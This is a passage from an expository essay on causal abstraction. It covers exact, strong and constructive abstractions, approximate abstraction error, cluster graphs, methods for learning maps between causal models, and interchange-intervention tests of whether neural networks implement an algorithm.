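We can also avoid assuming an equilibrium. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) notes that this assumption can be a bad approximation, and uses interventions that fix a variable's whole path over time. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) describes linear processes that keep fluctuating, with a separate equation for each frequency. If X has an effect γ on the next value of Y, and Y has an effect β on its own next value, the coefficient of X in the equation for Y at frequency zero is γ/(1 − β). This is the effect of a permanent change in X, and it matches the equilibrium formula.

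### Choosing the allowed interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would stop being exact if we allowed more interventions. The two models, the list of interventions for each and the maps between them determine whether the summary is exact, but we choose which interventions to list. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", perhaps because we can control the variables involved.

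The fewer interventions we allow, the less an exact summary tells us. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, a model in which barometers cause storms can be an exact transformation of one in which air pressure causes both, because it only has to reproduce the observed probabilities. Beckers and Halpern consider the definition too permissive, partly for this reason. At the other extreme, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that knowing the results of every do-intervention is enough to identify an entire causal model. But few averages or totals can give an exact summary when every intervention is allowed. Zhu and colleagues think it is impractical to use only unambiguous aggregates, and *Phenomenological Causality* expresses doubt that many of the large-scale variables in everyday use satisfy any consistency condition, however weak.

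The list of allowed interventions also affects whether two descriptions with different graphs count as consistent. In the earlier example of a firm, years of service affect total pay but not base pay. Suppose the allowed interventions are to do nothing, to set years of service, or to set both variables at once. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though only one of them has an arrow. This is no longer true if we also allow setting total pay alone, because base pay would then depend on years of service.

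We could restore exactness by also allowing interventions that make one variable depend on another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses a definition broad enough to include them. We can again picture its example as two coins, where we replace the first coin with a record of whether the coins differ. Turning the first coin to heads then means setting the record according to which side the second coin shows. If we allow such interventions, every reversible change of variables is exact. The two pay models would then be consistent with each other even if the firm could set total pay alone, so exactness would give us no reason to prefer either graph.

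## Which summaries count as abstractions?

An exact transformation guarantees that two models give matching results for a chosen list of interventions. Beckers and Halpern argue that this isn't enough to make one model a summary of the other, because some exact transformations connect models that have nothing in common. They propose a series of stricter definitions, ending with one in which each macro-variable has a separate group of micro-variables.

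### Unrelated models

Their simplest counterexample works for any two models, such as models of a doorbell and a pavement. The bell rings if someone presses it, and the pavement is wet if it rains. Suppose nobody ever presses the bell, it rains every day, and the only allowed intervention in either model is to do nothing. Let τ take every state of the bell to "rain and a wet pavement". The translated bell model and the pavement model both give rain and a wet pavement with probability 1, so the pavement model is an exact transformation of the bell model. Mapping every state of the pavement to "unpressed and silent" likewise makes the bell model an exact transformation of the pavement model.

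Beckers and Halpern blame the definition for letting modellers pick probabilities that hide the differences between the models, and for letting them pick ω separately from τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out a related problem. When several detailed states have the same probability, τ can shuffle them without affecting the match, even if the result has no causal meaning. In one of its examples, the summary variable that should stand for one micro-variable takes its value from a different micro-variable.

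### Agreement under every distribution

Suppose we write a second pavement model in which the pavement is wet whatever the weather. If it rains every day and we never intervene, this model agrees with the original. But a uniform transformation has to work for every distribution of the detailed model's outside influences, including those with dry days. On a dry day, the pavement is dry in the original model but still wet in the second, so the second model fails this requirement.

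Beckers and Halpern prove that we can check this condition without using probabilities, at least if the allowed interventions form a countable list. Let M(u, i) be the state of a model when its outside influences have the values u and we carry out intervention i. If L is the detailed model and H is the summary, then H is a uniform transformation of L exactly when some function τ_U translates the outside influences so that, for every u and every allowed i:

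τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

To see why, consider a distribution that gives one u probability 1. The summary must match the detailed model's state after every intervention, so some setting of its own outside influences must produce all those states. Pairing each u with such a setting gives τ_U.

Beckers and Halpern write that their unrelated models fail this test, but the models pass with the maps above. Whatever happens to the bell, τ maps the result to rain and a wet pavement, and the pavement model gives the same result if we assume rain. To exclude the pair, we also need the same article's condition that τ be surjective, which means that every state of the summary must correspond to at least one detailed state.

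Surjectivity also prevents a summary from containing more than the model it summarises. Without it, we could add a volcano to the pavement model and define τ so that the volcano is always quiet. The equations for an eruption could then be anything, because no detailed state would map to one.

### Letting τ determine ω

Suppose the hall light always copies the kitchen light in one house, while the two lights are independent in another. The only intervention allowed in the first house is setting the kitchen light, and the only one allowed in the second is setting both lights the same way. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω maps "switch on the kitchen light" to "switch on both lights", corresponding interventions always produce the same state in both models. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although only one has an arrow between the lights. Beckers and Halpern object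 that two different models can't each be a higher-level description of the other.

The fault lies with ω, which turns an action on one light into an action on two while τ leaves the lights alone. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. For any intervention do(X = x), take all the combinations of values in which X = x, ignoring the equations, and apply τ to each one. If the results are exactly the summary states in which Y = y, the intervention becomes do(Y = y). With Rst(x) for the set of states in which X = x, the rule is:

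ω(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

If no intervention on the summary fits, ω is undefined and the comparison leaves that detailed intervention out.

In the lights example, setting the kitchen light to "on" is compatible with the hall light being on or off. τ leaves the states of both lights unchanged, so under the rule the action translates to switching on only the kitchen light. In the second house, this has no effect on the hall light, so the models give different results. A τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation that uses this rule, with both τ and τ_U surjective.

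### Allowing every intervention on the summary

A τ-abstraction still depends on a list of allowed interventions. In the earlier example of a firm, one model used total pay and the other used base pay, and a short list of allowed interventions made each an exact transformation of the other. With the same list, each is also a τ-abstraction of the other. So this definition allows some pairs of models that summarise each other.

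Strong abstraction removes the list. Every possible intervention on the summary must correspond to some detailed intervention, and the models must agree for every detailed intervention that τ can translate. The two pay models now fail, because fixing service, base pay or both never fixes total pay while leaving service free. Neither model is a strong abstraction of the other, but this doesn't tell us which description is better.

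Beckers and Halpern think some useful summaries will fail this test too. In one of their examples, we summarise a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels by counting the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. For example, if the whole upper half is black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. We therefore can't set one count and leave the other free to take any value, although we can set both together. A single count of the black pixels in the whole region covered by the two halves would be a strong abstraction.

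A summary can also fail because τ mistranslates an intervention. Suppose the detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and the summary contains its kinetic and potential energy. A 2 kg object can have any combination of these energies, depending on its speed and height, so the rule translates "set the mass to 2 kg" as "do nothing". But setting the mass of a 1 kg object to 2 kg doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern suggest allowing only interventions that set all three quantities or none. The energies are then a τ-abstraction, but not a strong one.

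Their last example of this kind is abstract, but we can picture it as two rooms, each with its own lamp, and a third lamp that shines into both. The summary records whether there is light in each room. We can set either room to light or dark without fixing the other, so every intervention on the summary is available. Suppose each lamp is off half the time, independently of the others. If we remove the shared lamp, every combination of light and dark is still possible, so the rule again translates our action as doing nothing. But removing it raises the probability that both rooms are dark from an eighth to a quarter.

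### A separate group for each variable

The shared lamp causes trouble because both macro-variables depend on it. In a constructive abstraction, each macro-variable is a function of its own group of micro-variables, and no two groups overlap. Some micro-variables may belong to no group, in which case the summary ignores them. Formally, if Z₁, …, Zₙ are the groups, then:

τ(Z₁, …, Zₙ) = (τ₁(Z₁), …, τₙ(Zₙ))

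Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) agrees that it is the most common, and finds that it is the only kind that can meet the article's conditions for a realistic model.

In their example, a campaign runs two advertisements and 99 voters decide on a proposal. The detailed model contains the advertisements, each vote and the total in favour. The summary contains the advertisements, the number of votes in favour from each of three groups of 33 voters (G₁, G₂ and G₃), and whether the proposal passes. It passes if G₁ + G₂ + G₃ is at least 50. The detailed model has about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations of votes, while the summary has 39,304 combinations of group totals.

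In the previous section, we had to leave interventions on individual votes off the list. With a constructive abstraction, τ determines which interventions have a counterpart:

| Detailed intervention | What it fixes in the summary | Intervention on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first advertisement | The first advertisement runs | Run the first advertisement |
| Make 20 people in the first group vote yes and the other 13 vote no | G₁ is 20 | Set G₁ to 20 |
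| Make one person in the first group vote yes | G₁ is between 1 and 33 | None |
| Set the recorded total to 70 | The proposal passes | Make the proposal pass |

There are more than 570 million ways to choose the 20 people in the second row, and all of them have the same effect on the result. Setting G₁ is therefore an unambiguous manipulation.

In the original example, the members of each group, such as older wealthy voters, suburban mothers or young single people, respond to the advertisements in the same way. A constructive abstraction doesn't require this. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* sets up the example so that the summary's outside influences record how each person is inclined to vote, which means the equation for G₁ can add up 33 different responses. The summary would be just as exact if we sorted the voters alphabetically into three groups. It does depend on every vote counting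 equally towards the result. If the voters were shareholders with different numbers of shares, two ways of getting 20 votes from a group could have different effects. We can therefore use the definition to check that a proposed set of variables works, but it doesn't pick out one set.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes another kind of summary, which merges states according to how their causes affect them. If A causes B and B causes C, merging states of B can leave the chain intact either because the merged states have the same effect on C, as in causal feature learning, or because they always occur in the same proportions, whatever the value of A. The earlier example of two patterns of brain activity, one always twice as likely as the other, meets the second condition. Setting the merged state then means picking one of the two patterns at random,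 in those proportions.

The strictest definitions have a flaw if taken literally. Suppose we summarise the gas grill by the knob and the flame, leaving out the gas level. Cutting off the gas is compatible with any combination of knob position and flame, so the rule for ω translates it as doing nothing, even though it puts out the flame. On this reading, the summary isn't even a strong abstraction, although Beckers and Halpern count leaving out such variables as a constructive abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* avoids the problem by comparing models only after interventions that set whole groups of micro-variables.

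### Does every strong abstraction have separate groups?

A constructive abstraction is strong by definition. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps with "a few minor technical conditions", which they don't specify. If so, any summary that supported every intervention on its variables would have to build each one from a separate group of low-level variables.

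Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, prove the conjecture for linear models with a linear τ, assuming that there are no hidden common causes and that effects don't cancel out. Overlapping groups cause trouble because the effect of setting one group's total can depend on how we set it. Suppose two flats each get heat from their own radiator and the same amount from a shared pipe. We can raise the first flat's total to 3 kW with 1 kW from its radiator and 2 kW from the pipe, or with 2 kW from its radiator and 1 kW from the pipe, but the second flat gets 1 kW less in the second case.

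Englberger and Dhami say they have found strong abstractions that are not constructive, but their examples aren't strong in Beckers and Halpern's original sense. The macro-variables in these examples are weighted sums of micro-variables, like C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂ for the two particles. Beckers and Halpern consider only interventions that hold micro-variables at fixed values. Fixing one particle's position doesn't fix C, and fixing both positions fixes D as well, so no allowed intervention sets C and leaves D free, as a strong abstraction would require.

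John Wentworth raised a more serious challenge in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a LessWrong forum post. He first suggested a fluid as a counterexample. We can describe a fluid by following each particle, or by recording the mass and momentum in each region of space. Particles move between regions, so no region corresponds to a fixed group of particles. In a later comment, he withdrew this example because it isn't a τ-abstraction. A researcher who had also tried to build counterexamples reported that each of theirs either wasn't strong or contained cycles. Wentworth then proposed another counterexample, in which one micro-variable scrambles the others and τ unscrambles them.

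We can check a small version of it by hand. Two children, Ann and Bob, sit at two desks and may have swapped places. The detailed model records whether they have swapped and whether the child at each desk has a hand up. The summary records whether Ann has a hand up and whether Bob does. Each child's decision whether to raise a hand is an outside influence, independent of where they sit.

- Telling them where to sit changes neither child's decision, so it correctly translates as doing nothing.
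- Raising the hand of whoever is at desk 1, without fixing the seating, has no counterpart in the summary.
- Fixing the seating and raising the hand of the child at Ann's desk raises Ann's hand and leaves Bob free to decide.

We can set either child's hand, or both, and the two models agree after every intervention that τ can translate, so the summary is a strong abstraction. But Ann's and Bob's variables both depend on the seating and on both desks, so they don't have separate groups.

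This shows that the conjecture is false without an extra condition, but not whether a minor one would be enough. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, from February 2026, still describes the conjecture as open. It also states, without proof, that limiting the detailed interventions to ordinary ones amounts to requiring separate groups in its own framework. The classroom seems to be an exception to this claim.

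If we had recorded what each child does instead of what happens at each desk, each macro-variable would have had its own micro-variable, even though the children would be no different. Whether a summary is constructive therefore depends on how we divide the details into micro-variables, as well as on the system itself.

### Three ways to simplify a model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that we can build any constructive abstraction from three operations:

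1. drop a variable;
2. merge several variables into one;
3. merge several values of a variable into one.

In the voting example, merging 33 individual votes produces a variable with about 8.6 billion values, one for each way the group can vote. Merging the values with the same number of votes in favour leaves 34 values. If we only wanted to know how the advertisements affect the result, we could then drop the group totals.

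Separating the operations makes it easier to see where a summary goes wrong. Merging variables loses no detail, but we can then only set them together. If we drop a variable, we can no longer represent interventions on it, and if it was a common cause, its effects are left with correlated outside influences. Only merging values can make a manipulation ambiguous, as when we replace HDL and LDL with their total.

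*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* proposes a stricter standard, which compares the mechanisms of the two models as well as the results of interventions. Suppose a thermostat that nobody ever adjusts controls two radiators, and a summary includes only the radiators. Since the thermostat never changes, the radiators' temperatures aren't correlated, and the summary can represent them as separate. This summary is a constructive abstraction in the article's sense. The stricter standard excludes it because both radiators' mechanisms include the same thermostat, which the summary represents as two independent parts. The article leaves open how many useful abstractions would meet this standard.

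### Changing an equation instead of a value

The interventions so far are hard, meaning they hold a variable at a fixed value. A soft intervention gives the variable a new equation instead. A firm that decides to pay everyone £30,000 plus £2,000 for each year of service is making a soft intervention on total pay. Massidda and others extended causal abstraction to soft interventions in 2023.

Soft interventions are harder for a summary to reproduce. In the café example, we merged the white and grey signs because they have the same effect on the customer. Suppose we persuade the customer to come in only when the sign is grey. This is a soft intervention on the customer's behaviour, and no equation that uses only "food" and "no food" can reproduce it. The same problem arises whenever we merge two values of a cause, because someone could make the effect respond to the difference between them.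 We can therefore expect a summary to handle only some soft interventions, and again we have to choose which.

Geiger and colleagues prove that soft interventions on single variables combine the way hard ones do. If we change the equation for one variable twice, the second change replaces the first, and the order of changes to different variables doesn't matter. We can therefore treat a set of soft interventions as hard interventions on a new variable whose values are equations. For the firm, this variable would be its pay policy, with values such as "£40,000 for everyone" and "£30,000 plus £2,000 a year".

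### Graphs over clusters of variables

All these definitions compare equations or probabilities, but researchers often know only part of a causal graph. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) distinguishes these functional abstractions from graphical ones, which relate only the graphs. The main graphical example is the cluster graph, which has an arrow from one group of micro-variables to another if any member of the first directly causes a member of the second.

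A cluster graph is useful when we know how large parts of a system affect each other but not how their components do. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) gives the example of economists who know that consumption affects investment, but not how firms affect each other or how households affect each other. A cluster graph represents every detailed graph that is consistent with it, so any conclusion we draw from it must hold for all of them.

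Tara Anand and colleagues proved in 2023 that we can draw such conclusions with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for working out the effects of interventions from a graph. Anything the rules establish for the clusters is also true in the detailed model. Englberger and Dhami extend this result to graphs that leave out some variables as well as grouping others, provided the omitted variables are not common causes.

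In the storm example, we can put the air pressure over the town and the pressure to the east into one cluster. The resulting graph is enough to show that correcting for the cluster gives the true effect of moving the barometer's needle, which is none. But a cluster graph doesn't show which values of the merged variables we can also merge, so we can't use it to justify correcting for a coarser variable, such as whether pressure is low anywhere. Correcting for that variable gave the wrong answer because it merges values with different effects.

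Massidda and colleagues show how much more a functional abstraction requires than a cluster graph in linear models. Suppose one heater is in a hall and another in a distant shed. A cluster graph has an arrow from the heaters to the hall's temperature, because one of them affects it. But we can't replace the heaters with their mean power, because a kilowatt in the shed doesn't warm the hall. In general, a functional abstraction can have an arrow from one macro-variable to another only if every micro-variable that contributes to the first affects at least one that contributes to the second, directly or through variables that the summary ignores.

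Clusters can also create cycles. If this year's price affects sales, and sales affect next year's price, a cluster containing both prices both affects sales and depends on them. The standard theory of cluster graphs forbids such groupings. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* removes this restriction by extending d-separation and the do-calculus to clusters that form cycles. We can then group the variables however we like and still draw valid conclusions, so the graph gives us even less reason to prefer one grouping to another.

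## What if a summary is only approximately right?

The definitions of abstraction so far require an exact match, which a tiny change can break. A summary that uses the mean power of two heaters is exact if each warms the hall by 3°C per kilowatt. If one of them instead warms it by 3.01°C per kilowatt, the summary is no longer exact, even though nobody in the hall would notice the difference.

Few real systems have components with exactly equal effects. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that even the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, is inaccurate for real gases. The El Niño model that Chalupka and colleagues built from wind and temperature maps is also an approximation. Beckers and colleagues think this is true of high-level models in science generally, so they ask how large a summary's error is.

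### Measuring the error

They start with a distance d between states of the summary, such as the difference in degrees between two temperatures. For each detailed intervention i and each setting u of the outside influences, they measure the distance between the summarised result in the detailed model L and the result of the translated intervention in the summary H. The error is the largest of these distances:

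error = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The minimum means that we translate the outside influences in the most favourable way. If the error is zero, the summary is a τ-abstraction.

If we know how likely each setting of the outside influences is, we can use the average distance over these settings instead of the largest. Or, if small mistakes don't matter, we can use the probability that the distance reaches some threshold.

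Taking the worst case over detailed interventions can also be too strict. We could set a room's average temperature to 21°C by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a version that assigns a probability to each way of carrying out an intervention on the summary, and averages over these ways. It still takes the worst case over the summary's own interventions. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, average over all the interventions:

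e(τ) = Σ_i q(i) D( τ(P_L^do(i)), P_H^do(ω(i)) )

Here D is a distance between probability distributions, and q(i) is the weight of intervention i. Felekis and colleagues use equal weights, but a modeller can give more weight to the interventions that matter most.

These choices can determine which of two summaries is better. Suppose each kilowatt from a first heater warms the hall by 5°C and the kitchen by 1°C, while each kilowatt from a second warms them by 2°C and 4°C. Both heaters are normally off. Summary 1 includes only the first heater, and summary 2 only the second. Each is correct about its own heater and predicts no change when we turn on the other.

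| Action | Error of summary 1 | Error of summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first heater at 1 kW | None | 5°C in the hall, 1°C in the kitchen |
| Run the second heater at 1 kW | 2°C in the hall, 4°C in the kitchen | None |

If we care only about the hall, summary 1 is better, with a worst-case error of 2°C against 5°C. If we care only about the kitchen, summary 2 is better, with 1°C against 4°C. If we add the errors in the two rooms, both summaries total 6°C.

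Which summary is better also depends on how we weight the interventions. If we care only about the hall and use each heater equally often, the average error is 1°C for summary 1 and 2.5°C for summary 2. But if four fifths of our interventions use the second heater, the average error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6°C for summary 1 and 0.2 × 5 = 1°C for summary 2, so summary 2 is better.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the researcher. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to this for two reasons. First, the researcher would have to decide how much each macro-variable matters before knowing whether it is worth having. Second, the researcher would need to know what the model is for, and could then simply judge it by the actions it leads to.

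They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares probability distributions without needing a distance between the values. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws an observation from one distribution if it lands heads and from the other if it lands tails, and shows us only the observation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits of information the observation gives us about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The distance is the square root of the divergence.

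This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it ignores how far apart the values are. If the hall is certain to reach 20°C, confident predictions of 21°C and 90°C count as equally wrong.

### Errors in a chain of summaries

Researchers often simplify a model in stages. This works with exact transformations because applying one after another gives another exact transformation. When the steps are approximate, we would like the total error to be no larger than the sum of the errors at each step. Rischel and Weichwald show that some common error measures don't guarantee this.

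In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, which they measure on a scale from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the first. With both machines at their highest setting, the original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1. The chance is about 17% after the first simplification and about 1% after the second. (The article gives the last figure as 0.01%, but its formulas give about 1%.)

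Rischel and Weichwald first measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that often happens. The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, which add up to 0.61, but the error of the final model compared with the original is 1.52. The second step's error looks smaller than it should because we are comparing the final model with one that already makes higher temperatures too rare. Rischel and Weichwald show that each step's error can be as small as we like while the final model's error compared with the original is as large as we like.

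With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, which is less than their sum. Rischel and Weichwald prove that this always holds:

error(M → M″) ≤ error(M → M′) + error(M′ → M″)

The proof relies on two properties of the distance. Going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly, and processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart.

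A distance between values can lack the second property. Suppose a detailed climate model predicts that the Pacific will be 0.45°C warmer than normal, when the true figure is 0.55°C. The detailed model's error is only 0.1°C, but the official threshold for El Niño is 0.5°C, so a summary that records only whether there is an El Niño is wrong. Beckers and colleagues prove that if a detailed model has an error of α and we then summarise it exactly, the summary's error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which summarising stretches the distance between the true and predicted states. If we instead start with an exact summary and then approximate it, the error is at most α.

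Error bounds are useful because we can rarely compare a model with the whole truth. Suppose experiments show that a detailed model is within 0.1 of reality, and a summary is within 0.2 of the detailed model. Then the summary is within 0.3 of reality, and we don't need to repeat the experiments. This assumes that we measure the summary's variables and carry out its interventions as the maps between the models specify.

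### Summaries that lose causally relevant detail

Some summaries, such as total cholesterol, have large errors because they merge states with very different effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) addresses causal inference with lossy summaries, which discard information that matters.

In the earlier example, medium total cholesterol gave a 10% risk of heart disease if HDL was high and an 80% risk if LDL was high. The single prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 45%, which is off by 35 percentage points in both cases.

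Now suppose our interventions produce high HDL 27% of the time and high LDL 73% of the time, the proportions in the population. The overall risk is 61%. Rischel and Weichwald's method combines the two cases before comparing them with the summary, so a prediction of 61% has no error. Beckers and colleagues measure the error in each case and then take the average. If the distance is the difference in risk, a prediction of 61% has an average error of 0.27 × 51 + 0.73 × 19 = 28 points. A prediction of 80% has a smaller average error of 0.27 × 70 = 19 points.

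The first method is better for a health service that wants to know how many people will become ill, and the second is better for a doctor who wants to be roughly right about each patient.

### Learning a map between two models

Two research groups may study the same system with different variables and not know how to translate between them. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one laboratory records smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, while another records only smoking and cancer. Several methods can learn part of the map between two such models.

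The method of Zennaro and colleagues starts with both full models and a list of which detailed variables correspond to which macro-variables. It then learns how the values of those variables correspond. Even one of their small test problems has 432 possible maps, and the number grows too fast to try them all. The method therefore lets each detailed value correspond partly to several values of the macro-variable, and gradually adjusts these shares to reduce the error while pushing them towards 0 or 1.

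It also penalises maps that never use some value of a macro-variable. When the researchers removed this penalty in one test, the two models agreed at least as well, with an error of 0.68 compared with 0.72 with the penalty. But the learned map was much further from the correct one, so a low error is weak evidence that a map is right.

Zennaro and colleagues also used real data from a French and a British research group on coating battery electrodes. Both groups set the comma gap, which helps to control the coating's thickness, and measured the mass loading, which is the amount of coating per square centimetre. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), the British model has measurements from two places on the electrode, while the French model has a single figure. Zennaro and colleagues learned a map from the British model to the French one and used it to add translated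 British data to the small French dataset. They then tried to predict the mass loading at a gap setting they had left out of the French training data. Felekis and colleagues later repeated these tests with their own method. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Training data | Test data | Zennaro and colleagues | Felekis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data without one gap setting | French data at that setting | 1.86 | 1.40 |
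| The same, plus all the British data | French data at that setting | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| The same French data, plus British data without that setting | French and British data at that setting | 1.22 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the translated data reduced the error by more than 85% in both studies. The table doesn't show which method learned the better map, because the results already differ in the first row, where neither study used a map. The errors also varied widely around these averages. Better predictions show that the translated data were useful, but not that the map was causally correct, which nobody could check.

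The method of Felekis and colleagues needs both causal graphs, the intervention map ω, and data from each intervention, but not the equations of either model. It uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability with the smallest total penalty. For each pair of matching interventions, the method moves probability from the detailed states to the summary states. The penalty for a move is smaller if the two states are compatible with more of the same pairs of interventions. The method also makes the results for related interventions consistent with the do-calculus.

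In a simulation of smoking, tar and cancer, their method had an error of 0.010. The error was 0.013 when they kept the same costs but treated each pair of interventions separately, and 0.087 when they replaced the costs with a standard measure of how many values differ. Most of the benefit therefore came from the intervention map, which the researchers had supplied. In a version with only two interventions, the standard costs did slightly better.

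Massidda and colleagues propose a method that needs only observational data, but assumes that the models are linear, with non-normal outside influences and no hidden common causes. It requires a large set of detailed observations and a smaller set in which someone has also measured the macro-variables. It works in three steps:

1. Use the smaller set to find the weights that turn micro-variables into macro-variables.
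2. Apply these weights to the larger set, and use LiNGAM to find the graph of the macro-variables.
3. Use that graph to rule out arrows between micro-variables, which makes the detailed graph quicker to find.

In simulations with 25 to 50 micro-variables, the method found the detailed graph about as well as LiNGAM alone, and much faster, once the number of paired observations approached the number of micro-variables. With too few pairs, it ruled out arrows that were in the true graph.

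D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, make do with even less. They assume no interventions, no known graphs and no paired observations. They need only separate observations at each level, and at least partial knowledge of which micro-variables belong to which macro-variable. Their semantic embedding principle states that if we translate a state of the summary into the detailed description and then summarise it again, we must get the original state back. In their linear version, V is a matrix of weights, Vᵀ summarises, V translates back, and the principle becomes:

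VᵀV = I

For example, if a macro-variable is 0.6 times one micro-variable plus 0.8 times another, we translate its value y into the micro-variable values 0.6y and 0.8y. Summarising these gives 0.36y + 0.64y = y.

Many maps pass this test. If the micro-variables are the positions of the two particles from an earlier example, which are independent and each have a variance of 1, the weights 0.6 and 0.8 give a macro-variable with a variance of 1, and so does swapping them. Moving the first particle would change the macro-variable by a different amount in each case, but we can't determine which weights are right by observing the macro-variable. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the solution isn't unique. They simulated 12 micro-variables and two macro-variables and supplied the correct groups. Their methods matched the distributions well but often found weights far from the true ones.

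They also tested their method on brain scans. The detailed data were real recordings from 45 regions of one person's brain, but the researchers generated the macro-level data from a map they had chosen. The method recovered this map when they told it how the 45 regions were grouped into 14 larger ones. When they used eight functional networks and left the grouping uncertain, it found the right groups only if there was little uncertainty. This tested whether the method could find a map known to exist, not whether those networks are good causal variables.

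| Method | What researchers supply | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|
| Zennaro and colleagues | Both models, and which variables correspond | How the values correspond |
| Felekis and colleagues | Both graphs, the intervention map, and data from interventions | A map from detailed states to summary states |
| Massidda and colleagues | Detailed observations, some paired with measurements of the macro-variables | The weights and both graphs |
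| D'Acunto and colleagues | Separate observations at each level, and at least part of the grouping | The weights and the rest of the grouping |

In all four cases, someone has already chosen the macro-variables and modelled or measured them. Causal feature learning finds new macro-variables, but researchers must still specify which measurements belong to the cause and which to the effect.

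## What if the map between models may be anything?

A learned map between two models can have a low error and still be wrong, and the risk grows with the range of maps we allow. Artificial neural networks are a good place to study this. Each neuron has a number, called its activity, which depends on the activities of neurons in the layer before, so the network is a causal model whose equations we have in full. We can also read every micro-variable in the network and set it to any value, whereas in a brain or an economy we can measure and control only a few.

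Researchers who want to know how a trained network produces its answers often guess a simple algorithm, then check whether the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

### Swapping values between two inputs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. It uses a task that psychologists have given to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons. The task has two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if they are equal.

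Suppose we think that a certain group of neurons holds B₁. We run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity of those neurons. Then we run it on another input, the base, but replace the activity of the group with the recorded values. The algorithm predicts what should happen:

| | First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | square, star | match | differ | no |
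| Source | circle, star | square, square | differ | match | no |
| Base with B₁ from the source | circle, circle | square, star | differ | differ | yes |

The network answers "no" to each input alone, so a "yes" after the swap is evidence that we have found B₁. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

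Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with hand-chosen weights in which two neurons have the activities max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects. These activities are equal only if the objects match, so the two neurons together encode B₁, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. In trained networks, however, each neuron usually contributes to several variables. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and four co-authors could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on the task.

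They looked instead for variables in combinations of neurons. Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 1 for the base, and 1 and 5 for the source. Their sum and difference are 4 and 2 for the base, and 6 and −4 for the source. If the sum is our candidate for B₁, we change the base's sum to 6 and leave its difference at 2. This changes both neurons' activities, to 4 and 2. Apart from a change of scale, taking the sum and difference is a rotation, which describes the same activity along new axes.

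The method, distributed alignment search, finds a suitable rotation by repeatedly making swaps, comparing the network's answers with the algorithm's, and adjusting the rotation to bring them closer. The network stays the same. The researcher has to propose the algorithm and decide how many dimensions each variable may occupy, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions too.

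The search found a perfect match for a simple equality task and another for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". But the entailment variable consisted of smaller parts that recorded which words the network had received, while the equality variable had no such parts. Perfect swap accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has a variable for a relation or only for the things it relates.

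### A map that contains the algorithm

The definition of an abstraction doesn't require rotations. Zaghw and colleagues point out that if one model summarises another exactly, it also summarises every reversible translation of that model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any reversible map from a layer's activity to a new set of variables. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

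1. We could put all the possible inputs in a numbered list, as we can with texts.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
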